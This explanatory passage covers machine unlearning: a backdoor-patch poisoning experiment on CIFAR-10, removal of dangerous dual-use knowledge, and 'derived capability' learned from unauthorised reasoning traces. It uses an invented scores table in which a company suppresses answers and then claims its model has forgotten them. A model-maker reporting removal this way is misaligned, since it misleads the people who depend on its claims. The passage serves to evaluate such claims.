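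A developer who checks a sample of a huge dataset will find only some of the doctored examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this by adding a small patch of white pixels to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and labelling them all as the same category. A classifier trained on these images tended to put any picture with the patch in that category. They then identified between 10% and 100% of the doctored images for each unlearning method, and measured how often the classifier correctly labelled new pictures with the patch.

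Retraining without the identified images solved the problem when the developer knew all 500 doctored images, but did not help when the developer knew fewer than 80% of them. At 80%, 100 doctored images remain, or 0.2% of the training data, and they can be enough to teach the model the same behavior again. The retraining still counts as perfect influence removal because it removes everything the identified images contributed. The developer needs full removal here, meaning a model that never trained on any of the doctored images, including those nobody has found.

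Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) showed that this is sometimes possible. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. SSD removed the effect of the patch when the developer had identified only 50 of the 500 images, though it also lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the finding that methods do badly when less than 80% of the images are identified, but leaves out this exception.

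SSD failed completely at a second task, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. They suggest SSD failed because the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights, while the white patch depends on only a few. The most extreme weights were around 800 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set in the patch experiment, but less than 200 times as important in the swapped-label experiment. Retraining improved steadily as the developer identified more of the mislabelled pictures, so even an incomplete list was useful.

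Correcting a model differs from deleting private data in two other ways. The developer usually wants the model to give correct answers afterwards, so a method that makes it guess at random about the forget set works against this aim. Since doctored images are not confidential, the developer can also keep the known ones and use them to search for more, although this is difficult because attackers try to make their changes hard to notice.

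### Dangerous knowledge

Deleting a list of dangerous documents works only if the dangerous knowledge is confined to them. Bogen and colleagues think this may be true of some material, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Much other dangerous knowledge can be worked out from harmless sources. For instance, a school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. If the developer removes a hundred papers on those molecules but leaves the course, the model may still be able to derive the formulas. Removing the course as well would make the model useless to chemistry students.

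Full removal is therefore the better target, but somebody has to decide where the dangerous subject ends. This is hard because many facts are dual-use, meaning they have both harmful and beneficial uses, and how dangerous an answer is can depend on who receives it. Suppose a man has a recipe for a poison but doesn't understand one of the steps. A clear explanation of an ordinary chemical reaction could be all he needs, and the same explanation would help a student pass an exam. Removal can't withhold the explanation from him without also withholding it from the student.

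Some models are built to make such work easier. A model that proposes molecules for new drugs, for example, is meant to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires. It can't determine on its own whether a molecule is safe for people, because that takes laboratory experiments and clinical trials. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer, the belief that people could build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones.

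Removal may still be worthwhile even though it can't prevent all misuse. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out much of the biology related to weapons and saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The case for removing a fact is strong when it would greatly help an attacker and few others would miss it. The case weakens as the target grows from a few specialised techniques towards whole fields such as virology, where researchers and doctors would lose a useful tool.

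For knowledge that has to stay in the model, Bogen and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with other measures, such as filters and rules on acceptable use. A company that runs the model on its own computers can check each request and answer. If it publishes the weights instead, it can't force anyone to keep a filter in place, so it has more reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights.

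### A skill learned from unauthorised data

Training data can also teach a model a general skill, which makes it harder to decide what the model should lose. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that the forget set helped to create and that extends beyond its examples. One example is a poisoned model's response to a trigger word, which everyone wants removed. Their other main example is the model trained without permission on mathematical solutions from another company's model, where the developer would like to keep the skill.

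These solutions are reasoning traces, which set out each step of the working. Several AI companies forbid competitors from training on their models' output. Suppose one of them discovers that a competitor has done so and demands that it remove the traces' influence. The competitor fine-tunes its model to stop answering the problems in the traces, then reports that the model has forgotten them. The invented scores below show how the traces could still influence the model.

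| Model | Problems in the traces | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the traces | 95% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned to stop answering the problems in the traces | 2% | 60% |
| Retrained without the traces, if nothing else taught the skill | 41% | 40% |
| Retrained without the traces, if licensed solutions also taught it | 58% | 59% |

In the third row, the traces added 20 percentage points to the model's score on new problems. The fine-tuned model still has that advantage, so the company has kept most of what it gained from the unauthorised data. In the last row, the company also had permission to use similar solutions from elsewhere, and these were enough to teach the skill, so the model should keep it. The fine-tuned model behaves the same way in both cases, and only a retrained reference can show which one applies.

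The fine-tuned model also gets the problems in the traces wrong. A model that had never seen these problems would still solve 41% or 58% of them in this example, so a score of 2% shows that the company has blocked the answers.

Researchers usually check that unlearning has not damaged a model's general abilities, often including mathematics. If the third row is the correct reference, influence removal requires a fall from 60% to 40% on new problems, but such a check would record that fall as damage. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to test derived capabilities separately, on problems that aren't in the forget set, and to judge the scores by how close they are to the reference model's.

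Full removal would be the wrong target here because removing mathematical reasoning altogether would also take away what the model learned from textbooks the company was free to use. It is also doubtful that anyone could define the target, since Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities that a model can pick up from many kinds of data.

The company may be able to train the reference model in this case. If it used the traces only in fine-tuning, it can repeat fine-tuning without them, starting from the copy saved before that stage. If it mixed them into the pretraining data, Yoon and colleagues would accept a substitute, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or the best copy saved before the traces were introduced, provided the company states what the substitute can and cannot show.
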